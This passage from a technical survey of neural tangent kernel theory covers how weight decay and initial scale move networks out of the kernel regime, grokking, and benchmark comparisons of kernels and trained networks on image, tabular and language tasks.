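- at some time between (log α)/λ and (1 + c)(log α)/λ, the weights approach a stationary point of the problem of fitting every label with the smallest ‖w‖.

A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum but may not be the global minimum. The theorem also excludes ReLU, which is not smooth.

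The switch thus occurs at about time (log α)/λ. With λ = 0.001, this is 2,303 for α = 10 and 4,605 for α = 100. Once the network fits the labels, weight decay shrinks the weights to about αe^(−λt) times the fixed vector while hardly changing their direction. The network then behaves as if it had started at the smaller scale αe^(−λt). At the first time in the theorem, this scale is α^c, which is still large. It falls to 1 at time (log α)/λ.

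In the diagonal model with D = 2, the correspondence is exact. Decay makes uᵢvᵢ equal to α²e^(−2λt), and the formula βᵢ = 2α² sinh((Xᵀν)ᵢ) holds at every moment with αe^(−λt) in place of α. A single long run therefore passes through nearly the same solutions as separate runs with smaller and smaller initialisation scales. For the condition β₁ + 2β₂ = 2, with α = 10 and λ = 0.001, β₁ is about 0.39 at time 2,300, 0.10 at 4,600 and 0.01 at 6,900. The change takes a time of order 1/λ, so it is abrupt only relative to the wait before it, and only when α is very large.

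*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes the same two phases geometrically. The weights first converge quickly to the lazy solution, then drift slowly along the set of interpolating solutions towards smaller norms.

### Delayed generalisation

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues reported that networks trained on modular arithmetic could reach perfect training accuracy long before they did better than chance on new examples. They called this delayed generalisation "grokking". The switch away from the kernel solution would explain grokking if the kernel solution generalises badly and the later one generalises well.

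Lyu and colleagues reproduced grokking with a two-layer ReLU network of 1,024 hidden units, trained on 40% of all additions modulo 97. The network fitted the training data within 10⁶ steps, and test accuracy jumped to 100% after about ten times as many steps. With a learning rate of 0.002 and weight decay λ of 10⁻⁴, a time of 1/λ is five million steps, the same order of magnitude as the observed delay. Larger initial weights or weaker decay delayed the jump further.

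They also tested tasks for which the theory identifies both solutions. In one, a factorised model had to complete a 97 × 97 multiplication table from 5% of its entries. The kernel solution sets every unobserved entry to zero unless symmetry determines it. The table, however, has rank one and suits a bias towards small norms. The model fitted the observed entries in about 10 steps, but its test loss fell only after about 10⁶ steps.

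The switch can also reduce test accuracy. Lyu and colleagues constructed a classification task with a large ℓ2 margin, which favours the kernel solution. The test accuracy of a diagonal network trained on 32 examples first reached 100%, then fell to nearly 50% with further training, a pattern they call "misgrokking".

Their modular-addition network eventually generalised even without weight decay, but test accuracy rose from about 0% to 100% only as training time increased from 10^(10²) to 10^(10⁴). Such long times are consistent with Moroshko and colleagues' finding that training must reach extremely small losses to leave the kernel solution.

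In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) had already induced grokking on other data by enlarging the initial weights and using few training examples. With 1,000 film reviews and initial weights six times their usual size, a recurrent network fitted the training set within 100 steps but began to generalise only after about 1,000. With 200 molecules and initial weights three times their usual size, another network's test loss dropped sharply after about 10⁴ steps, even without weight decay. Neither network showed this delay at the usual scale. In a teacher–student task with doubled initial weights, the time to generalise was inversely proportional to the strength of the weight decay.

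Liu and colleagues attribute the delay to the weight norm, which weight decay must first reduce to a range where networks generalise well. Lyu and colleagues object that a homogeneous network can represent the same classifiers at every norm, so the norm alone cannot explain the difference in generalisation.

Experiments in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* support the objection. Tanishq Kumar and colleagues changed only the output multiplier, not the initial weights. Reducing the multiplier eliminated grokking on MNIST, on the teacher–student task and in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition.

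Grokking also occurred without any weight decay, while the weight norm was rising. In the main example, the target was the square of one linear combination of the inputs, and the initial kernel strongly favoured linear functions. The network first fitted the labels partly with a linear function, which raised its test loss. After 1,000 to 2,000 passes through the data, its hidden units began to align with the relevant direction and the test loss fell. A larger multiplier lengthened the delay and worsened the final result.

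In another test, Kumar and colleagues used eigenvectors of the initial kernel matrix as labels. The network generalised at once on the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, after a delay on the 70th, and not at all on the 100th. Grokking thus required a target that was poorly suited to the initial kernel but that the network could still learn from the available data.

Grokking without decay was possible in these experiments because the early, nearly linear fit was imperfect and the remaining error continued to change the features. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, show that weight decay always leaves such an error. For a homogeneous network of degree D with a fixed kernel and the loss ½‖f(X) − y‖² + (λ/2)‖w‖², the part of the labels along a kernel eigenvector with eigenvalue μ keeps the fraction

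Dλ/(μ + Dλ)

as error. With D = 2 and λ = 0.001, this is 0.2% for μ = 1 but 50% for μ = 0.002. The largest relative errors therefore remain in the patterns that the kernel represents most weakly.

Pracher and colleagues argue that these errors then strengthen the tangent kernel along the directions the task needs, over a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηλ), where η is the learning rate. In a network trained on addition modulo 97, periodic structure in the kernel continued to sharpen after training accuracy had levelled off. The predicted scaling held across a grid of 7,560 settings for small ReLU networks and 1,890 for a transformer. Too much weight decay prevented networks from generalising, or even from fitting the training data. The derivation follows a single direction and assumes that the error strengthens the kernel there, so it does not prove that every such network will grok.

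*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) gives upper and lower bounds on the grokking delay for stochastic gradient descent with weight decay. The delay grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the norms of the memorising and generalising solutions.

### Grokking with a fixed kernel

Linear models, whose kernel cannot change, also produce a delay proportional to 1/λ. Such a delay therefore does not show that a network has left the kernel regime, as Pracher and colleagues themselves point out. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that grokking occurs in ridge regression trained by gradient descent with weight decay, and bounds its duration. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, attributes the delay in linear models to directions in weight space that leave the training predictions unchanged. Only weight decay acts along these directions, so the weights shrink slowly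 along them.

In the linear model with one training input (1, 2) and label 5, gradient flow from (2, −1) quickly reaches (3, 1). Decay then slowly removes what is left of the starting vector, and the weights become approximately

(1, 2) + e^(−λt)(2, −1).

With λ = 0.001, the prediction for the input (1, 0) falls from 3 to 1.74 at time 1,000 and 1.10 at time 3,000, while the training error stays close to zero. Making the starting weights ten times larger lengthens the delay by about 2.3/λ, as in the theorem of Lyu and colleagues. But the delay here ends when the model reaches the minimum-norm kernel solution, and the delay in their theorem ends when the network leaves it. Telling the two cases apart requires measuring whether the tangent kernel changes.

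A weak signal can also cause the delay. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, study inputs with one small feature of size ε that determines the label and many noise features. The model learns the noise weights directly but represents the coefficient of the useful feature as a product uv. When ε is small, the model uses the noise features to fit much of the training data before uv has grown. With 400 examples and 395 noise features, it grokked without weight decay. With 360 noise features and ε = 0.01, a weight decay of 0.001 prevented it from reaching 95% test accuracy. The product uv makes the tangent kernel change, but the slow growth comes from the weak signal and does not require large initial weights.

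Random noise during training can also move a network away from the kernel solution. Lyu and colleagues describe a diagonal model trained with squared loss, no weight decay and fresh noise added to the label at every step. The model first stays near the interpolator that gradient flow reaches. After on the order of 1/η² steps, where η is the learning rate, it moves along the set of interpolators towards a sparse target.

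*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) treats grokking as a move between two regions of weight space with nearly zero training loss. The paper ranks the regions by the local learning coefficient, which is smaller when a larger volume of nearby weights fits almost equally well. This ranking identifies which region a Bayesian would favour given enough data but does not predict when training will reach it, so it is compatible with an exit from the kernel regime.

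### Penalising distance from the initial weights

One can penalise ‖w − w₀‖², the squared distance from the initial weights, instead of ‖w‖². In the linear example above, a very small penalty of this kind leaves the solution at (3, 1), whereas weight decay moves it to (1, 2). In the kernel regime, this penalty acts as a ridge penalty, so as it shrinks to zero, the solution approaches the interpolator that gradient flow reaches without a penalty.

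If a homogeneous network of degree D has zero initial output, its initial weights are perpendicular to every tangent feature, because ∇f(x; w₀)·w₀ = D f(x; w₀) = 0. Shrinking them does not change the linearised model's predictions, so training with weight decay can still pass through the kernel solution. The real network leaves that solution later because the shrinking weights make it less lazy.

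Outside the kernel regime, the anchored penalty also changes the result. *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (Whittle, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the model f(x) = w₁w₂x and one training example, x = 1 with label 1. Every pair with w₁w₂ = 1 fits it. Gradient flow from (2, 0) ends at about (2.06, 0.49), because it conserves w₁² − w₂². A vanishingly small anchored penalty then moves the weights to about (2.11, 0.47), the interpolating point nearest the start, whereas weight decay moves them to (1, 1). All three solutions compute the same function here, but in a larger network these shifts can change predictions away from the training inputs.

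Whittle and colleagues prove that, for networks with smooth nonlinearities and well-conditioned weight gradients, this bias remains even as either penalty shrinks to zero. But the speed of the drift is proportional to the penalty, so stopping training well before a time of order 1/λ largely avoids the drift.

One proposal is to measure distance along the curved surface that gradient flow follows instead of in a straight line. Finding this distance takes too much computation for large networks, so the penalty uses the square of an approximation, the length of the path the weights have travelled. Under exact gradient flow, this penalty is equivalent to early stopping. It reportedly helps when a pretrained network learns a new image or language task, where weight decay can erase useful information in the initial weights.

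## Measurements on real data

Pushing a network into the kernel regime usually lowers its accuracy on image data, but on small tabular datasets the NTK does as well as trained networks or slightly better. The size of the gap on images depends on how one measures it, because some linearised networks in the experiments below never fitted their training data.

### Linearised networks on CIFAR-10

In 2019, Chizat and colleagues trained VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, which contains 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. They multiplied the network's output by a factor α, which they varied from 1 to 10⁷, and subtracted the initial function so that the output started at zero. As α grew, test accuracy fell and then levelled off, which suggests that the network had reached its linearised limit.

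They then made VGG-11 eight times wider and ResNet-18, a network with shortcut connections between layers, seven times wider. They trained each network both normally and with α = 10⁷. With α = 10⁷, the hidden units switched on for the same test images before and after training, so these networks were effectively linear in their weights.

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
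| VGG-11, normal | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, linearised | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet-18, normal | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet-18, linearised | 55.0% | 56.7% |

Linearisation lowered test accuracy by 28 and 34 percentage points. But the linearised networks misclassified 39% and 45% of their training images, so these figures do not measure the kernel interpolator. The networks had more than enough weights to fit every label, but gradient descent was too slow to find a solution that did so.

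Chizat and colleagues traced the slow training to the eigenvalues of the tangent kernel. For 500 images and ten outputs, the kernel matrix has 5,000 eigenvalues. About ten of them (the largest 0.2%) were roughly ten times larger than the rest, which fell approximately as 1/i, where i is the eigenvalue's rank by size. Errors along directions with small eigenvalues therefore took too many steps to remove. Images made of random pixels gave a similar pattern, so the problem seems to come from the architecture rather than the photographs.

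Methods that do not learn their features can do much better than this on CIFAR-10. Two earlier ones reached 82.3% and 84.2% accuracy without data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the images to the training set.

### Exact convolutional kernels

Arora and colleagues avoided slow training by computing the NTK of infinitely wide convolutional networks exactly and solving the linear equations for the interpolator directly. This takes a lot of computation because CIFAR-10 has 2.5 billion pairs of training images, and each pair requires comparing about a million pairs of pixel positions in every layer.

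They compared each kernel with a network of the same architecture and 1,024 channels per layer, trained with squared loss. To keep the comparison fair, they left out data augmentation, weight decay and batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. Half of the architectures used global average pooling, which averages the last layer's features over all positions in the image.

| Layers | Network, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling | Network, pooling | Kernel, pooling |
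|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0% | 64.5% | 63.8% | 70.5% |
| 4 | 60.2% | 65.5% | 80.9% | 75.9% |
| 6 | 64.1% | 66.0% | 83.8% | 76.7% |
| 11 | 69.5% | 65.9% | 82.9% | 77.4% |
| 21 | 75.6% | 64.1% | 83.3% | 77.1% |

With pooling and at least four layers, the networks lead by 5 to 7 points, far less than the gap of about 30 points for the linearised networks. Without pooling, the kernel is ahead up to six layers, and the network overtakes it only because its accuracy keeps rising with depth while the kernel's does not. The kernel's win at three layers without pooling is doubtful because that network never fitted all its training data. However, the reported network accuracies are the best of three learning rates, which may overstate the networks' performance slightly.

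Pooling improves the kernel by 6 to 13 points, so the choice of architecture can matter more than the choice between a network and its kernel. Arora and colleagues also replaced the exact kernel with the weight gradients of random networks with 128 channels, which reduced accuracy by as much as 5 points on just two CIFAR-10 classes, aeroplanes and cars. Some of the linearised networks' shortfall may therefore come from their finite width.

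Fully connected networks often do not show the gap. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* varied the output multiplier on several image datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. Fully connected networks generally did better in the lazy regime, while convolutional networks did better outside it. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) similarly reported in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* that infinite-width kernels outperformed finite-width fully connected networks but not finite-width convolutional ones.

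### Changing the initial scale while fitting every label

Woodworth and colleagues trained networks on MNIST from different initial scales, using one hidden layer of 5,000 ReLU units and cross-entropy loss. They tuned the learning rate separately for each scale. Every network reached 100% training accuracy and a loss below 10⁻⁵. The test error was about 1.4% when they multiplied the standard initial weights by 2 or less, and about 2.4% when they multiplied them by 50 or more. The difference amounts to about 100 of the 10,000 test images.

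They trained only the output layer as a stand-in for the kernel and obtained an error of 2.7%. This baseline leaves out the hidden layer's contribution to the tangent kernel, and its 5,000 random features only approximate the infinite-width limit. The exact two-layer NTK had a much lower error of 1.51% in Bietti and Bach's ridge regression, almost the same as the small-scale network's error here.

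The kernel's inductive bias may therefore explain only part of the rise to 2.4%. Part of the random initial function may also remain after training and contribute to the rise. Woodworth and colleagues describe no step that cancels the initial output in this experiment, and multiplying the weights of a two-layer network by 50 multiplies that output by 2,500. A network trained with cross-entropy loss also has no finite interpolator to converge to.

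A second experiment trained convolutional networks similar to VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, without data augmentation. After 2,000 passes through the data, the networks had fitted every training image at every scale, and the test error was again higher at large scales. This supports the view that leaving the kernel regime helps convolutional networks, and poor training accuracy does not complicate the comparison between scales as it does in the results of Chizat and colleagues. The output-layer baseline, however, reached a training accuracy of only 50.4%.

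In all these experiments, the standard initial scale gave good test errors and lay just below the scale at which the kernel regime began. This fits Woodworth and colleagues' advice to use the largest scale that still generalises well. Chizat and colleagues, however, conclude that networks with good performance are far from lazy. The two groups used different architectures and training procedures, so both may be right about their own networks.

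### Learning from a teacher with three hidden units

The target function for real images is unknown, so it is hard to say why the kernel does worse on them. Chizat and colleagues also ran a test with a known target, a teacher network with three ReLU units. A student network with 50 hidden units learned from 1,000 noiseless examples in 100 dimensions, starting from zero output. As the variance of its initial weights increased, its test loss rose and then levelled off at exactly the value for the linearised model. They also recorded the lowest test loss during training, to check that the poor results at large scale were not due only to a lack of early stopping.

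The theory of sample requirements predicts this failure, because 1,000 samples in 100 dimensions are too few for the kernel to learn much more than the linear part of a target.

Chizat and colleagues then increased the student's width. With the output factor 1/√m, which leads to lazy training, the test error was high at large widths, but with 1/m it stayed close to zero. This second comparison used an ordinary random start, so the result for 1/√m also includes the leftover initial function. Both tests favour the student because the target has the same form as the network and depends on only three directions. They show that feature learning can have an advantage, but not how often it does on real data.

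### Two regressions that depend on each other

El Khoury, Vaiter and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks*, tested the effect of initial scale on a two-level problem. At the inner level, a network learns to predict a quantity g(z; ω) from an input x, where ω is a list of adjustable parameters. The outer level adjusts ω so that the inner network's predictions also match a second set of labels, y. To decide how to change ω, the method compares the inner network with another network trained directly on y. Some methods for estimating cause and effect have this structure.

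Both networks had 500 hidden units and the output factor 1/m. El Khoury and colleagues varied the variance of each network's initial first-layer weights from 0.001 to 100 and averaged the results over five runs. The test losses at both levels were lowest when both variances were small, and rose when either was large. If the network trained on y had a large variance, the variance of the inner network made almost no difference. More training data reduced the loss in every setting but did not change the ranking of the settings.

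A bad initial scale in one network can thus spoil the result for both. The experiment provides only limited evidence about the NTK interpolator, though. The data are synthetic, and z depends on x only through the sum of its 20 coordinates, so a network has only one relevant direction to learn. Training also stopped early, so the networks did not interpolate the data. The output weights started at zero, which made the first layer's initial gradients zero. The initial tangent kernel therefore came from the output layer alone and was smoother than the full NTK.

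El Khoury and colleagues also tested the kernel theory in a setting where it should hold, using networks with 8,000 hidden units and two-dimensional inputs. They chose targets of known smoothness and varied the number of examples from 100 to 25,600. The error of the two-level method fell at about the predicted rates after they subtracted a constant for other sources of error. The theory described the lazy networks well, even though networks outside the kernel regime did better in the first experiment.

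### Small and large tables of data

Geifman and colleagues compared the NTK with simpler kernels on 90 classification datasets from the public UCI repository, each with fewer than 5,000 examples. They took the scores for the NTK, neural networks and random forests (which combine many decision trees) from an earlier study on the same datasets. For larger problems they used SUSY and HIGGS, two datasets of particle-physics events with 5 million and 11 million training examples. They measured performance on these two by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

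| Method | 90 small datasets, mean accuracy | SUSY, AUC | HIGGS, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTK | 81.95% | 87.67% | 82.09% |
| Laplace kernel | 81.74% | 87.67% | 82.00% |
| Gaussian kernel | 81.46% | 87.69% | 81.97% |
| γ-exponential kernel | 82.25% | 87.69% | 82.28% |
| Random forest | 81.56% | – | – |
| Neural network | 81.02% | 87.50% | 81.60% |
| Deep neural network | – | 87.90% | 88.50% |

On the small datasets, the NTK's mean accuracy was 0.9 points higher than the neural networks'. The NTK was also more consistent, coming within 5% of the best method's accuracy on 72% of the datasets, compared with 60% for the networks. These differences are small compared with the spread of accuracies across datasets, which has a standard deviation of about 14 points. All the methods had tuned settings, so the results support the NTK as a practical kernel more than they support pure interpolation.

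On HIGGS, the deep network puts a random pair of examples in the wrong order 11.5% of the time, against 17.9% for the NTK. The simpler neural network does slightly worse than the NTK, so a trained network does not always beat the NTK. On SUSY, the deep network leads by only 0.2 points despite the millions of examples, so a large dataset does not guarantee a large gap. Geifman and colleagues fitted the kernels on both datasets with a fast approximate method, so exact kernel regression might give somewhat different results.

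### The NTK and the Laplace kernel on the same data

In these comparisons, Geifman and colleagues multiplied the standard kernels by the lengths of the two inputs, as in the NTK without biases. This raised the Laplace kernel's mean accuracy on the small datasets from 81.12% to 81.74%. Its accuracy was then close to the NTK's on each of the 90 datasets. On a regression problem with 460,000 songs, the two kernels also had similar mean squared errors, 79.8 for the Laplace kernel and 80.0 for the NTK.

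The Gaussian kernel performs about as well as the other two kernels, although its Hilbert space is strictly smaller, so the equality of those two kernels' function sets does not seem to explain these results. The γ-exponential kernel, exp(−c‖x − x′‖^γ), does slightly better than the NTK. Its extra parameter γ controls how sharply the kernel peaks and so changes which functions its space contains. On these datasets, the behaviour of the eigenvalues at very high frequencies evidently matters little for accuracy.

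Geifman and colleagues found the same for images. They built convolutional versions of the standard kernels by applying each kernel repeatedly to small patches, then compared these versions with the convolutional NTK on CIFAR-10, without global pooling. Accuracy was 66.4% for the NTK, 65.2% for the Laplace version, 66.8% for the Gaussian and 67.0% for the γ-exponential. Comparing images patch by patch contributes much more to the NTK's accuracy than the formula derived from the ReLU network.

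### How far the tangent kernel moves

A more direct test of the kernel regime is to measure the tangent kernel before and after training. The simplest measure is the number of hidden units that switch on or off for the same inputs, which Chizat and colleagues used in their CIFAR-10 experiments. Woodworth and colleagues instead used the angle between the initial and final weight gradients in their small teacher–student test.

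More recently, researchers have also studied what the kernel changes into. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, followed the tangent kernels of several architectures on simple tasks. During training, the kernels began to give higher similarity to examples with the same label, and the measured agreement between the kernel and the labels tracked the progress of training.

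Their work builds on a formula that Pedro Domingos published in 2020. For gradient flow on half the mean squared error, it is

f_T(x) = f₀(x) − (1/n) Σᵢ ∫ K_t(x, xᵢ)(f_t(xᵢ) − yᵢ) dt, for t from 0 to T,

where K_t is the tangent kernel at time t. This is the exact training equation integrated over time, so it holds for networks that learn features as well as for lazy ones. Guo and colleagues extend it to stochastic gradient descent and Adam, with an error proportional to the learning rate.

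Domingos concluded that every model trained by gradient descent is approximately a kernel machine, but his formula does not make such a model equivalent to the NTK interpolator. If the kernel changes during training, its values depend on the labels and on the whole course of training, so it cannot be computed beforehand.

Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, measured how many directions the tangent features use. For a kernel with eigenvalues μᵢ on the training data and a weight penalty λ, the effective dimension is

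Σᵢ (μᵢ/(μᵢ + λ))².

An eigenvalue of 10λ adds 0.83 to this sum, and one of 0.1λ adds 0.008. In networks trained with weight decay, the effective dimension was much lower after training than at initialisation, so the tangent features had become concentrated in fewer directions.

This change can improve the guarantees for a network. Kharel and colleagues bound the expected gap between training loss and test loss for labels with Gaussian noise of variance σ² by

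σ√(8RD/n) + 2σ²D/n.

Here R is the expected training loss and D is the expected effective dimension after training, corrected for the network's curvature. With σ = 1, R = 0.5 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.83 for D = 1,000 and 0.22 for D = 100. In the experiments, scores based on this theory closely tracked the observed gaps on synthetic and real data.

The bound assumes that training ends at a local minimum that responds smoothly to changes in the labels. It also concerns new noisy labels at the same inputs, so it doesn't cover predictions for new inputs. Weight decay itself can end the kernel regime, so the measured compression does not show that the networks would have left that regime without weight decay.

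### Fine-tuning language models

Large language models usually learn general features from a great deal of text before fine-tuning adapts them to a particular task. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023) tested whether fine-tuning is lazy, using 14 language tasks. When they phrased a task as filling in a missing word, which resembles the model's original training, fine-tuning often behaved like a kernel method.

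That study uses the tangent kernel at the pretrained weights, which already contain features learned from text. The NTK is the kernel at random initial weights, so its interpolator would make very different predictions. Fine-tuning can therefore be lazy even after extensive feature learning during pretraining. This also fits the criterion for lazy training, since a pretrained model may need only a small change in output to solve a familiar kind of task.
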